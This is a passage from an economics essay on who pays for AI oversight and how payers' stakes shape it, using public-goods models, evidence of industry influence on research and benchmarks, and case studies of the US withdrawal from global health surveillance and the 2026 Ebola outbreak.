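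One such motive is what Andreoni later called warm glow, the satisfaction of having contributed. Consider first a donor without it, who has an income of 2 and maximizes x × G, where x is the donor's own consumption and G is total giving. This donor gives 1 alone, but only 0.5 if somebody else gives 1 first. If the donor also values their own gift, g, and maximizes x × G × g, they give about 1.33 alone and about 1.22 after somebody else gives 1. In this example, warm glow reduces crowding out from 50% of the other person's gift to about 12%.

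This helps a government that wants to add to what donors already pay, but it becomes a problem if the government later leaves. The donor who cut back by 0.5 will then restore the full 0.5, while the donor who enjoys giving will add only 0.12. Reputation and influence can have the same effect as warm glow. A company that funds AI audits mainly for its reputation has little reason to change what it gives when a government pays for more audits or stops paying.

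### Goods that depend on the best or weakest contribution

In all of these examples, the public good depends on the sum of the contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some public goods depend instead on the largest contribution or the smallest. He called these the best-shot and weakest-link rules, respectively.

When several organisations investigate different AI accidents, what society learns from the incident records is roughly the sum of their findings. If one investigator leaves, the others can partly fill the gap.

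A published method for detecting deception in AI models is closer to a best-shot good. If one method catches 90% of cases and another catches 60% of the same cases, everyone will use the first and the second adds nothing. If the funder of the better method leaves, the published method will remain useful until it stops working on newer models. But other funders may have seen no point in maintaining a rival, so nobody may be ready to develop the next version.

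Monitoring for criminal use can be a weakest-link good. Suppose five developers each have a model that could help a criminal commit the same fraud, and each developer monitors its own users. The criminal will choose the developer that monitors least, so extra spending by the other four achieves little. If the largest developer stopped monitoring, the others could not make up for it by watching their own users more closely. They would have to persuade it to resume or, if it gave them access, pay for the monitoring themselves.

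Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. A participant who gives less to a weakest-link good lowers the result for everyone, including themselves, while one who gives less to a best-shot good may lose nothing if somebody else gives more. Many real goods fall between these extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) models "weaker-link" goods, for which small contributions limit the total most but no single one determines it. Monitoring would fit this description if some criminals chose a developer for convenience rather than looking for the one that monitored least.

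## How the payer's interests shape what gets overseen

In the square-root example, each actor had a single stake in oversight as a whole. But an actor may gain a lot from one component and very little from another, and it will spend accordingly. The result is provider bias, the difference between the oversight a payer funds and the oversight all beneficiaries together would choose.

### A payer with unequal stakes

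Suppose oversight has two components, testing for accidents and measuring slow social effects such as changes in hiring. Both follow the earlier benefit curve, 20√G, so society would do best to spend 100 on each. The payer, an AI company, gets half the benefit of accident testing, since an accident could drive away customers and bring lawsuits. It gets only a twentieth of the benefit of measuring social effects, because those effects fall mostly on other people. By the earlier rule, the company spends 100f² on a component if it gets a fraction f of the benefit.

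| Component | Company's stake | Company spends | Benefit to society | Best amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident testing | 0.5 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Measuring slow social effects | 0.05 | 0.25 | 10 | 100 |

The company buys a quarter of the best amount of testing but only a four-hundredth of the best amount of measurement. Part of the loss comes from how it divides the money, since splitting the same 25.25 evenly between the two would raise society's benefit from 110 to about 142.

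The square-root curve exaggerates the imbalance. If spending were proportional to stakes, the company would spend 50 and 5. But start-up costs make the imbalance worse. The company gains only 0.25 from measuring social effects, so almost any start-up cost would stop it from measuring them.

Some findings would cost the payer money. For an AI company, these might come from an investigation of whether its chatbot makes teenagers dependent on it. Suppose this work also brings society 20√G, after counting everyone's gains and losses, and the company's stake is −0.1. The company will spend nothing on it. If somebody else spends the best amount, 100, the company loses 20, so it would pay up to 20 to prevent the work. Society would then forgo a net gain of 100. The people who would benefit together have far more at stake, but they are a latent group and are unlikely to raise the money to outbid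 the company.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites asbestos as a real example. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung disease in their workers, but no remedy would have preserved their profits, and they did not disclose what they knew.

### Bias without bad intent

A payer can bias the evidence even when everyone involved acts honestly. Suppose ten research groups study whether an AI product harms its users. Five use a method that finds harm in 80% of studies, and five use one that finds it in 20%. If each group publishes one study, half of the studies find harm. Now suppose the company that makes the product funds the five groups that use the second method, and each of them publishes three studies while the other groups still publish one. Only 7 of the 20 studies now find harm, though no researcher has changed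 their methods or views. The company may sincerely believe that it is funding the better scientists.

Philosophers of science use the term "industrial selection" for companies funding scientists whose methods tend to produce results that favor the companies. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, drug companies did this in heart research by funding scientists whose methods tended to find that a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats was safe and effective. Those scientists often became prominent because of the funding.

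Payers other than companies have interests too. A government might avoid studying its own use of AI, and a foundation might fund people who share its view of the risks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. But *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, which discusses health research, says the evidence of harm is strongest for commercial money.

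A payer's interests can affect which subjects are studied, which methods are used, who gets access, and what is published. They can also lead people who hope to be paid again to censor themselves. Each of these influences needs its own test. For instance, checking whether a study's methods are fair won't show whether its subject is important.

### The choice of subject

One test for bias in the choice of subject is to compare the topics of funded and independent work. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) did this for 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms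 themselves, which is more likely to reveal harms the platforms cause.

The study cannot show whether companies changed researchers' priorities or chose researchers whose priorities already suited them. The public faces the same gap either way, but the remedies differ. If companies only choose researchers, another funder can fill the gap by supporting the people they passed over. If companies change researchers' priorities, researchers also need protection from their funders.

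Food companies show a similar pattern. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of research projects sponsored by food companies, 40% of which concerned lack of exercise and 10% highly processed food. But *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that studies disagree about whether commercial ties skew academic research in general. Many of those studies asked researchers for their impressions, and researchers may not notice what has influenced them.

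*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored how thoroughly reports evaluated seven kinds of social impact, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. AI developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison favors the third parties, because the researchers searched specifically for third-party evaluations of those impacts but scored developers on every release.

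The decline in developers' reporting on environmental costs is better evidence. Their average score for this reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025, so developers had been able to report these costs and largely stopped. One company interviewee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

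A subject may also be neglected because it is hard to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with high-stakes issues in deployed systems, such as persuasion or medical use. Academics have different funders and still neglect these issues, perhaps because they cannot get the data.

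### The choice of method

One test of whether a payer's interests have shaped a study's design is whether another reasonable design would give a different answer on the same subject. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the standards for statistical significance in several studies involving Meta. In one study of Facebook's benefits to well-being, the company's researchers treated a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 10% of the time. A collaboration between Meta and academics on possible harms to the 2020 US election used a stricter standard, which adjusts for testing many hypotheses at once. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, but classed the result as not significant because the adjusted figure was 7.6%, which would have passed the standard in the well-being study.

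Adjusting for many tests is good practice, so someone who read only the election study would have no reason to object. Readers can see the problem only by comparing the standard for harms with the standard for benefits.

Drug companies can get a favourable result by choosing what to compare their product with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same one. Such a trial could not show that a rival's drug worked better, however carefully the company ran it. This helps explain the "funding effect" that *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes, in which results favour the sponsor regardless of a study's methodological quality.

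AI benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare their models, allow similar choices. Suppose one model answers 90% of coding questions and 50% of safety questions correctly, and another answers 70% and 80%. On a test with equal numbers of each, the first model scores 70% and the second 75%. If four fifths of the questions are about coding, the first scores 82% and the second 72%. Whoever chooses the mix of questions can therefore determine which model ranks higher, even if every question is fair.

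Esposito and Zhang think this sort of selection is a more common way to capture a benchmark than changing the scoring afterwards. Whoever runs the benchmark also decides how hard it is and when to retire it. In their model, a firm has more reason to influence these decisions when more depends on the score. A law that made a good score a condition of sale would therefore make the benchmark more useful to regulators but also give firms more reason to manipulate it.

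Payers also want different things from a test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) distinguishes tests that help engineers find errors from those that help buyers choose a model or regulators judge whether it is ready for use. Developers have an obvious reason to fund the first kind, so regulators may have to rely on results that don't show whether a model is ready.

Keeping benchmark questions secret may not solve this. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which benchmarks gave reasoning and coding more weight than they had in users' needs. Withholding the questions and their weighting brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few. The simulation is meant to suggest hypotheses, not to predict real markets. One plausible hypothesis is that secrecy stops developers from preparing for the test but doesn't correct a poor choice of what to test.

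### Control of access and publication

Outsiders rarely know which studies went unpublished unless researchers record each study in a public registry before they begin. *Negative pressure wound therapy* reports that one manufacturer sponsored about two thirds of the randomised trials of this wound treatment, and concludes that the available data could not show how this had affected the field. Similarly, if one payer funds most AI oversight, there may be too little independent work to reveal that payer's influence.

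A registry doesn't help if the company controls the data. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that the data omitted nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no sign that the omission was intentional, but outsiders had no other data to check Meta's against.

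In the example with a negative stake, the company would pay up to 20 to prevent an investigation. If the investigators need its data, it can refuse to provide it, which costs almost nothing. Reuel and colleagues found that only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the workers who label data and moderate content, and third parties reported almost nothing about them either. Outsiders can test a public model for bias, but they cannot find out how much a developer pays its labellers unless somebody tells them.

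Evaluators can at least disclose when a company refuses to give them information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that they be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

### Self-censorship

People who hope for more money or data may avoid a subject without anyone asking them to. Auditors whose clients choose and pay them face the same temptation. Abandoned ideas leave no record, so the best test is whether people choose different subjects when their chances of getting more money or data change. For example, one could compare evaluators whose funding has ended for unrelated reasons with those who still expect a renewal.

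There is little evidence of this quality. *The 'snowball effect'*, on alcohol-industry funding, notes that little research exists on how scientists decide whether to seek industry money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that researchers who use a platform's official data service may hesitate to publish work based on data they collected without permission, for fear of losing access. That fear is reasonable, since X told some researchers to delete their existing data or pay $42,000 a month.

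Some researchers would have a lot to lose if company support ended. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' study of articles about social media, a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. This suggests that a few long relationships matter more than the overall number of researchers with company ties, though it doesn't show that any of these researchers held back.

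### How private co-benefits raise spending and tilt it

Suppose that every pound the company spends on accident tests also brings it 50 pence worth of good publicity, at its rivals' expense. It will now keep spending until the next pound returns only 50 pence, not counting the publicity. Its spending on accident tests rises from 25 to 100, which is the best amount for society. But it still spends 0.25 on social effects, so their share of the total falls from about 1% to a quarter of 1%.

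Publicity could also correct the bias if it rewarded the neglected work. It would have to be worth 95 pence for every pound to raise the company's spending on social effects to 100.

Companies' concern for their reputation seems to strongly favour oversight of some subjects over others. Reuel and colleagues' interviewees said that companies concentrate on offensive and toxic content because it threatens their reputation, and one called the environment a "touchy subject" that companies avoid reporting on so as not to look bad. A regulator who wants more spending on oversight might encourage companies to publicise what they fund, but should expect most of the extra money to go to subjects that make the companies look good.

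### When payers need people less

A payer's stakes can also change over time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because they need them. States have relied on citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave rulers a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and took over much of the policing, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens. Firms would depend less on workers who can strike and customers with wages to spend. This could happen without anyone planning it, because governments and firms that refuse to replace people may lose out to rivals that do.

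The paper compares such governments to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a rentier state can buy the loyalty of the groups it needs. A government that lived on AI revenue might similarly keep paying for oversight, but have little reason to pay for the parts that protect people without influence. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, takes the comparison further, with the less plausible claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to believe of Saudi Arabia, a high-income country.

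Suppose a government has a stake of 0.4 in measuring AI's effects on jobs, because it loses income tax when people lose work, and it spends 16 on this measurement. If taxes on AI profits replace much of its income tax and its stake falls to 0.2, it spends 4. At a stake of 0.1, it spends 1. The stake could become negative if the findings led to restrictions that reduced AI profits. Its stake in preventing accidents might rise, however, since an accident could interrupt the revenue it now depends on. The government could therefore keep its total spending on oversight the same while it stopped measuring social effects.

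This would also make the change harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of the economy AI accounts for and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. These are slow social effects, so the payer would have less and less reason to measure them.

Pensioners are a problem for the argument because most no longer work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them. One obvious reason is that they vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that votes may come to matter less, because a government that doesn't need people's cooperation can roll back their rights more easily. The disagreement is about whether elections can restrain a government that has little else to fear from its citizens. Oil states give only limited evidence, since many were never democracies.

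*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stopped while some essential work still needed people, governments would keep some of their current stake.

*Position* recommends that governments pass its proposed tax before they lose the incentive to do so. The same reasoning applies to oversight. A government with a stake of 0.4 gains 16 from measuring effects on jobs, enough to cover a start-up cost of 10. With a stake of 0.2, it gains only 4, so it would not start a programme, but it might keep an existing one going.

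### When biased oversight still helps others

A company that pays only for accident testing still trains testers and develops methods, and others may use both for work the company would never fund. Research can also be valuable whatever its sponsor wanted. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer to draw attention away from smoking, but asbestos does cause lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are very critical of industry influence but don't want to end collaboration with companies, because it can give researchers data they could not otherwise get.

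Suppose a university has a stake of 0.2 in measuring social effects. It would gain 4, before start-up costs, by paying alone, so it won't pay if the start-up cost is 10. If using the company's software and hiring its former staff cuts the start-up cost to 3, the university will spend 4 on measurement, which is 16 times what the company would have spent.

For this to work, the company has to publish its methods or let its staff take their knowledge elsewhere, but technology companies generally bind their scientists with extensive non-disclosure agreements. The skills also have to transfer, but someone good at provoking dangerous answers from a chatbot may know nothing about labour markets. Another payer must also have a large enough stake and access to the necessary data.

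If both kinds of work need the same experts, the company's spending can make matters worse by bidding up their pay. Esposito and Zhang report that professionals hired by the platform micro1 to train and evaluate AI earned more per hour, on average, than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, which suggests that the best evaluators are already scarce.

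The greatest danger is that people will mistake the funded part of oversight for all of it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media research with industry ties received about twice as much attention as independent research, including in policy documents. A legislature impressed by good results from accident tests might decide that AI was under control and cancel its own work on social effects. In the two-component example, if a full programme of 100 were cancelled, society would lose a net gain of 100, which is more than the 75 it gets from the company's accident tests.

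## The United States and global health surveillance, 2025 to 2026

A payer can stop funding oversight even when its stake in that oversight has not fallen. The United States did this in 2025, when it began to withdraw from global health surveillance, the laboratories, surveys and field staff that track disease and death around the world. It had long paid for much of this surveillance, which, like AI oversight, protects people who never paid for it.

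### Whether the world needs one dominant payer

The economist Charles Kindleberger extended Olson's reasoning to countries. As Webb and Krasner (1989) explain in *Hegemonic stability theory*, he treated a stable world economy as a public good on which small and medium-sized countries free-ride. Only a hegemon, a state far more powerful than the rest, has both the means and the motive to provide stability alone, so a world with a hegemon is what Olson called a privileged group. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needs "one stabilizer".

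Hegemonic stability theory drew on two main examples, Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States after the Second World War. Its proponents blamed the economic disorder between the wars on the lack of a hegemon, since Britain was no longer able to lead and the United States was unwilling to. In the 1970s they warned that American power was declining and that instability would follow. Krasner was one of them, but in 1989 he and Webb found that world trade had kept growing faster than output. They also found that the American share of rich countries' output had held steady at about 40% since the early 1970s, so the prediction was never clearly tested.

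In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) objected that the theory assumes smaller states cannot act together. Snidal used simple models to show that a hegemon's decline could leave the whole group better off and spread the gains more fairly.

The square-root example shows how this could happen. Suppose a hegemon gets half of the benefit and four smaller states get an eighth each. The hegemon spends 25, the group gains 75, and each smaller state gets 12.50 for free. If the hegemon then declines until all five states have equal stakes, none would spend more than 4 alone. But if they agree to split every bill equally, each pays a fifth of the cost for a fifth of the benefit, so all five want the group to spend 100. The group then gains 100, or 20 for each state. However, a state could leave the agreement, let the other four spend 64, and get 32 for free instead of 20.

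The American withdrawal tests a different part of the theory from the one scholars debated in the 1970s and 1980s. The United States could still afford to pay in 2025, so its withdrawal shows what other payers do when the largest one can pay but chooses not to.

### How the United States left

According to Gostin (2025) in *The Trump presidency*, the United States spent over $12 billion a year on global health, more than five times as much as Germany, the next largest funder. It provided about 15% of the budget of the World Health Organization (WHO) and about a quarter of the money for the core work of WHO's emergencies programme.

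On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump gave notice that the United States would leave WHO. The country had to give a year's notice and pay what it owed, but Trump stopped all funding to WHO at once and ordered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, to stop communicating with it. A second order froze new foreign aid, and within days the State Department told nearly all existing aid projects to stop work. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most of them, had employed about 10,000 people. In March the government announced it would keep 15 legally required positions, and on 1 July it closed the agency.

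WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The United States had recently been giving more than $680 million a year, according to a government figure in CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* (2026). Over two years that would come to about $1.4 billion, somewhat more than the $1.1 billion cut. Because the budget is a plan and not a record of money received, these figures don't show whether other countries made up the difference.

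The United States' withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) took effect on 22 January 2026. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* (2026) reports that the country still owed $278 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. WHO said the withdrawal would not be complete until the United States paid, and the State Department said it would not pay. The notice period and the obligation to pay outstanding dues should have slowed the loss of American money, but did not.

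### The government's reasons

The government's main complaint was about WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), WHO was late to declare an emergency, praised China's response despite signs that China was suppressing information, and then failed to reform or to show independence from its members' political influence. The government said it closed USAID because of waste, poor accountability and the need to concentrate on national interests, according to *The cost of blind spots* (Mirugwe, 2026).

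These complaints are mostly about what the money bought. None of them contradicts the view that Americans benefit when somebody detects an outbreak abroad. In fact, the government said it would keep working on outbreaks through direct agreements with other countries, and its September 2025 global health strategy made keeping foreign diseases out of the United States the main objective.

Direct agreements appeal to the payer because it can choose what it funds and ask for something in return, but they don't reach everywhere. Gostin points out that WHO can work in places where Americans might not be welcome, and gives polio vaccination in Afghanistan as an example.

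### The influenza network

WHO's influenza network collects virus samples in more than 130 countries and sends them to seven large laboratories, one of them at the CDC. Twice a year, scientists use the results to recommend which strains the next flu vaccine should contain. When the United States' withdrawal from WHO took effect, the Infectious Diseases Society of America warned that the country would no longer take part.

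Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026) reports that CDC scientists still joined the February meeting by video and shared their data. The government said this did not change its position on leaving the WHO. Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Brown University, took the scientists' participation as a sign that the country had no other way to protect itself.

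WHO pays to ship virus samples, and shipments fell after US funding stopped. Many high-income countries then paid for their own shipping, which let WHO spend its money on shipping samples from poorer countries. WHO says that the number of samples shared eventually rose. This is some evidence for Snidal's argument, since a group of smaller payers took over work that had depended heavily on one large payer. Dan Jernigan, who led the CDC's work on infectious diseases until 2025, warned that the recovery did not mean things were back to normal.

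The United States can still use the recommendations because WHO publishes them, so in this respect it has gone from largest payer to free rider. But it may have lost some of the private benefits of contributing. Each year the CDC usually receives about a dozen candidate vaccine viruses, the raw material for mass-producing flu vaccine. By the end of August 2025 it had received two, a former CDC official told Michigan Public (2025). Jernigan also worried that the committee would have less reason to choose strains circulating in America. In February, however, the chosen strains included a virus from Pennsylvania that the CDC had analysed.

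### The Demographic and Health Surveys

For forty years USAID was the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which collect comparable data on subjects such as child deaths and HIV in low- and middle-income countries. In some countries they are the only surveys that represent the whole population. In early 2025 the US government ended a $236.8 million contract with ICF, the company that runs the programme, as Jerving (2026) reports in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. The contract was due to run from 2024 to 2029, and its cancellation halted more than two dozen surveys.

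The United Nations depends on these surveys for its population estimates. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports what share of the data behind the 2024 edition of those estimates came from the surveys.

| Type of data | Share from the surveys, all countries | Share from the surveys, least developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of children under five | 16% | 57% |
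| Adult deaths | 9% | 48% |
| Fertility | 10% | 24% |

For some countries the surveys supply 80% to 90% of the data. If the surveys were cancelled, researchers could still make estimates from earlier ones, but the data would be increasingly out of date, and a recent rise in child deaths might go unnoticed.

In July 2025, about five months after the funding ended, the Gates Foundation committed $39 million over three years. Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. ICF had kept the archive of past surveys online with its own money. By February 2026 the programme had 16 surveys under way, and by May it had released six new datasets in six months. Other funders, including the World Bank and UNICEF, help pay for individual surveys.

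Much of the rest has not resumed. ICF has fewer staff on the programme and has paused the revision of the core questionnaire, which normally takes five years and keeps the questions up to date in every country. The Gates-funded work doesn't yet cover assessments of health services or training tools. The DHS Program hopes to keep its user forum and learning materials online, but without active staff support. Some countries have postponed their surveys because they haven't found the money.

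In the earlier withdrawal examples, the remaining actors replaced between a sixth and two thirds of what the largest had paid. The cancelled contract was worth about $47 million a year if its cost was spread evenly over five years. The Gates grant provides $13 million a year, or 27% of that, and the Bloomberg money would bring the figure to 30% if spent over the same three years. This is a rough measure of replacement because it leaves out what other donors and host countries pay for individual surveys, and ICF says that some of the savings come from working more efficiently. Some of the 16 surveys may also be new, so the total doesn't show that most of the cancelled ones resumed.

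The model is less accurate in predicting who replaces the lost money. Under the model, the replacement money should come from actors who benefit greatly themselves, but the Gates Foundation, based in Seattle, gets little direct benefit from counting child deaths in Lesotho. Jacob Adetunji of the foundation said that it paid because this was the right thing to do. That is closer to the motives Andreoni added to the model than to a calculation of what the foundation had at stake.

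The surveys also depend on two kinds of spending: on each country's own survey, and on the common standards, quality checks and archive that make the surveys comparable across countries. A survey helps a country plan its health services, so its government has a reason to pay, and countries that had never relied on USAID continued their surveys without interruption. No country gets more than a small part of the benefit of comparability, and the Gates Foundation and a few others now pay for the shared work. Adetunji said that efforts to attract more donors had had limited success, and the foundation's grant ends in 2028. Other donors may be waiting because one has already paid, or they may have less money to give.

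So far, one large payer has mostly replaced another, though the new one is smaller. Rich countries shared the cost of shipping flu samples, but they have not shared the cost of the surveys' common standards on the same scale. One likely reason is that rich countries use the flu recommendations every year, while the surveys mainly measure people in poorer countries. A United Nations task force is due to propose a long-term arrangement in March 2027. If governments agree to share the cost, the surveys will fit Snidal's argument better than Kindleberger's.

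### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a rare species with no approved vaccine or treatment. By 2 December the country had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). It already had 246 suspected cases when it announced the outbreak, more than any other Ebola outbreak had when it became public, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026). Many critics blamed the American cuts for the late discovery.

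The accusation is plausible because USAID had paid for community surveillance, laboratory transport and rapid reporting in eastern Congo. Mirugwe thinks the cuts probably weakened detection but calls the evidence circumstantial. Mirugwe knew of no published data on which of these activities had stopped in the affected area, and no study had compared detection there before and after the cuts.

Genetic sequencing indicates that the outbreak began in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). Officials did not suspect Ebola until mid-April, and confirming it took about four more weeks.

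The wrong choice of test explains much of the second part. A laboratory in Bunia tested the first samples on 30 April, the head of Congo's national laboratory told Michigan Public (2026), and the results were negative. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test was designed for the Zaire species of Ebola and could not detect Bundibugyo. Scientists at the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus within 16 hours of receiving samples. The test used in Bunia would still have missed the virus if USAID had been open, though better-funded transport might have taken samples to Kinshasa sooner.

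The cuts could have mattered more in the first part, when a local health worker might have reported an unusual group of deaths. But doctors mistook some early cases for malaria or typhoid, and tests on some earlier clusters may have come back negative. Armed conflict and displacement made the area hard to monitor in any case.

Past outbreaks are inconclusive too. Mirugwe cites a study of African outbreaks of various diseases from 2017 to 2019, which found a median detection time of eight days, far shorter than the delay in 2026. But the West African Ebola epidemic began in December 2013 and nobody declared it until March 2014, although USAID was fully funded at the time. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the time from first case to first report in districts that lost American-funded surveillance with the time in similar districts that kept it.

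The choice of test also shows a weakness that existed before the withdrawal. In 2023 American agencies provided all of the $8.3 million in publicly recorded spending on research and development of Ebola tests. Akande and colleagues attribute the neglect of Bundibugyo tests to commercial demand, because large outbreaks had created a market only for Zaire tests. Whatever the cause, no other recorded funder was supporting the tests that American agencies overlooked.

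The evidence is stronger that American policy hampered the response after the outbreak became public. *How Trump's America First policy hit the Ebola response in Congo* (Abutaleb, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the closure of USAID disrupted supplies of medicines and equipment. The US government also barred citizens who had been in Congo within the previous 21 days from flying home. The aid organisation Samaritan's Purse said that Americans fell from 80% of the staff in its Congolese treatment centres to about 20%. The health department replied that its response included work in Africa and at home. *Trump Gutted USAID. Congo Pays the Price in an Ebola Epidemic* (Gambino and Nabunya, 2026) strongly criticises the cuts, but also lists conflict, weak health services and the lack of an effective vaccine among the obstacles to containment.

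Containing an outbreak late is expensive. WHO and Africa's public health agency estimated that the Ebola response would need $1.58 billion from November 2026 to May 2027, according to Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026). USAID's main programme for building disease detection in partner countries had cost an estimated $245 million. A programme of that size would pay for itself if it had a 16% chance of preventing a response that expensive, even without counting the deaths. But a country that expected others to pay for most of the response would count only its own share of the saving.

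### A payer that changes its judgement

The United States still seems to have as much to gain from finding outbreaks early as it did before. In June 2026 CDC scientists wrote in *Notes from the Field* that work with international partners was essential to reduce the risk of Ebola reaching the United States (Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). But the government changed its judgement of how to protect Americans and what that protection was worth. Abutaleb and colleagues describe an Ebola policy that relied less on fighting the disease in Congo than on border controls, which mainly protect the country that pays for them.

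In Olson's model, an actor knows its own stake. But if a government gets half of the benefit in the square-root example and believes it gets only a tenth, it will spend 1 instead of 25. Everyone's net gain falls from 75 to 19, and the government's own gain falls from 25 to 9. A government whose stake had really fallen to a tenth would be right to cut its spending, but this one harms itself. It may never find out, because once surveillance has been cut, there is no record of what it would have detected.

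The administration would say that it had judged WHO's performance, not the value of surveillance. Poor performance could justify a smaller contribution, but even if half of the money were wasted, the government in the example would still do best to spend 12.50. Stopping altogether makes sense only if much more is wasted or the government can buy the same protection elsewhere. The case for withdrawal therefore depends heavily on whether the direct agreements can replace what WHO and USAID provided.

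Trump had already tried to leave WHO in his first term, and President Joe Biden reversed the decision on his first day in office. The country has decided to leave, stay and leave again within about five years, while its exposure to foreign diseases has hardly changed. A large stake gives a government a reason to pay, but the next government may still disagree. American funding for tests of AI models faces the same risk.

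Gostin argues that a later president could rejoin WHO quickly but would struggle to replace experienced staff and repair relationships with other countries. Mark Mather of PRB, a population research organisation, said that American money for the surveys is most likely to return if the costs are documented, the infrastructure is ready and the political will exists. The Gates grant helps with the infrastructure by keeping the archive and some of the surveys running. This lowers the start-up cost of returning, so even a government that valued the surveys only modestly might rejoin them.

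## What governments pay for in AI oversight

Governments tend to judge AI oversight by what it does for their own country. The United States government judged WHO in the same way when it left, saying it would protect Americans from foreign diseases by other means. Judging oversight by national benefit can justify a lot of spending, but it also affects which risks governments examine and who gets to see the results.

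### What a state stands to gain

Governments are also targets of cyberattacks. Late in 2026 attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were still under way. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

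Governments have a financial stake too. An attack that closes businesses reduces tax revenue, and so does AI that replaces workers, at least while the state depends on income tax. If services fail or many people lose their jobs at once, the government also has to keep order and pay for relief.

But a test of a new model may protect people in every country, and a government mostly counts the benefit to its own people. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a parliamentary committee that the "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people. In the square-root example, a government that gets a tenth of the world's benefit spends a hundredth of the amount that would be best for the world.

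Leaders may also discount benefits that arrive after they leave office. Suppose a country gets 0.3 of the benefit of each of two programmes. One detects cyberattacks and delivers its benefit within a year, so the country's leaders count the full 0.3 and spend 9. The other tracks changes in hiring and delivers its benefit evenly over twelve years. Leaders who count only the first four years act as if the country's share were 0.1, and spend 1.

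### Britain's institute

Bloomberg describes the UK AI Security Institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In October 2026, the UK government promised it another £120 million, or about $161 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. It has also attracted skilled technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Its testing software, Inspect, is available to anyone, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

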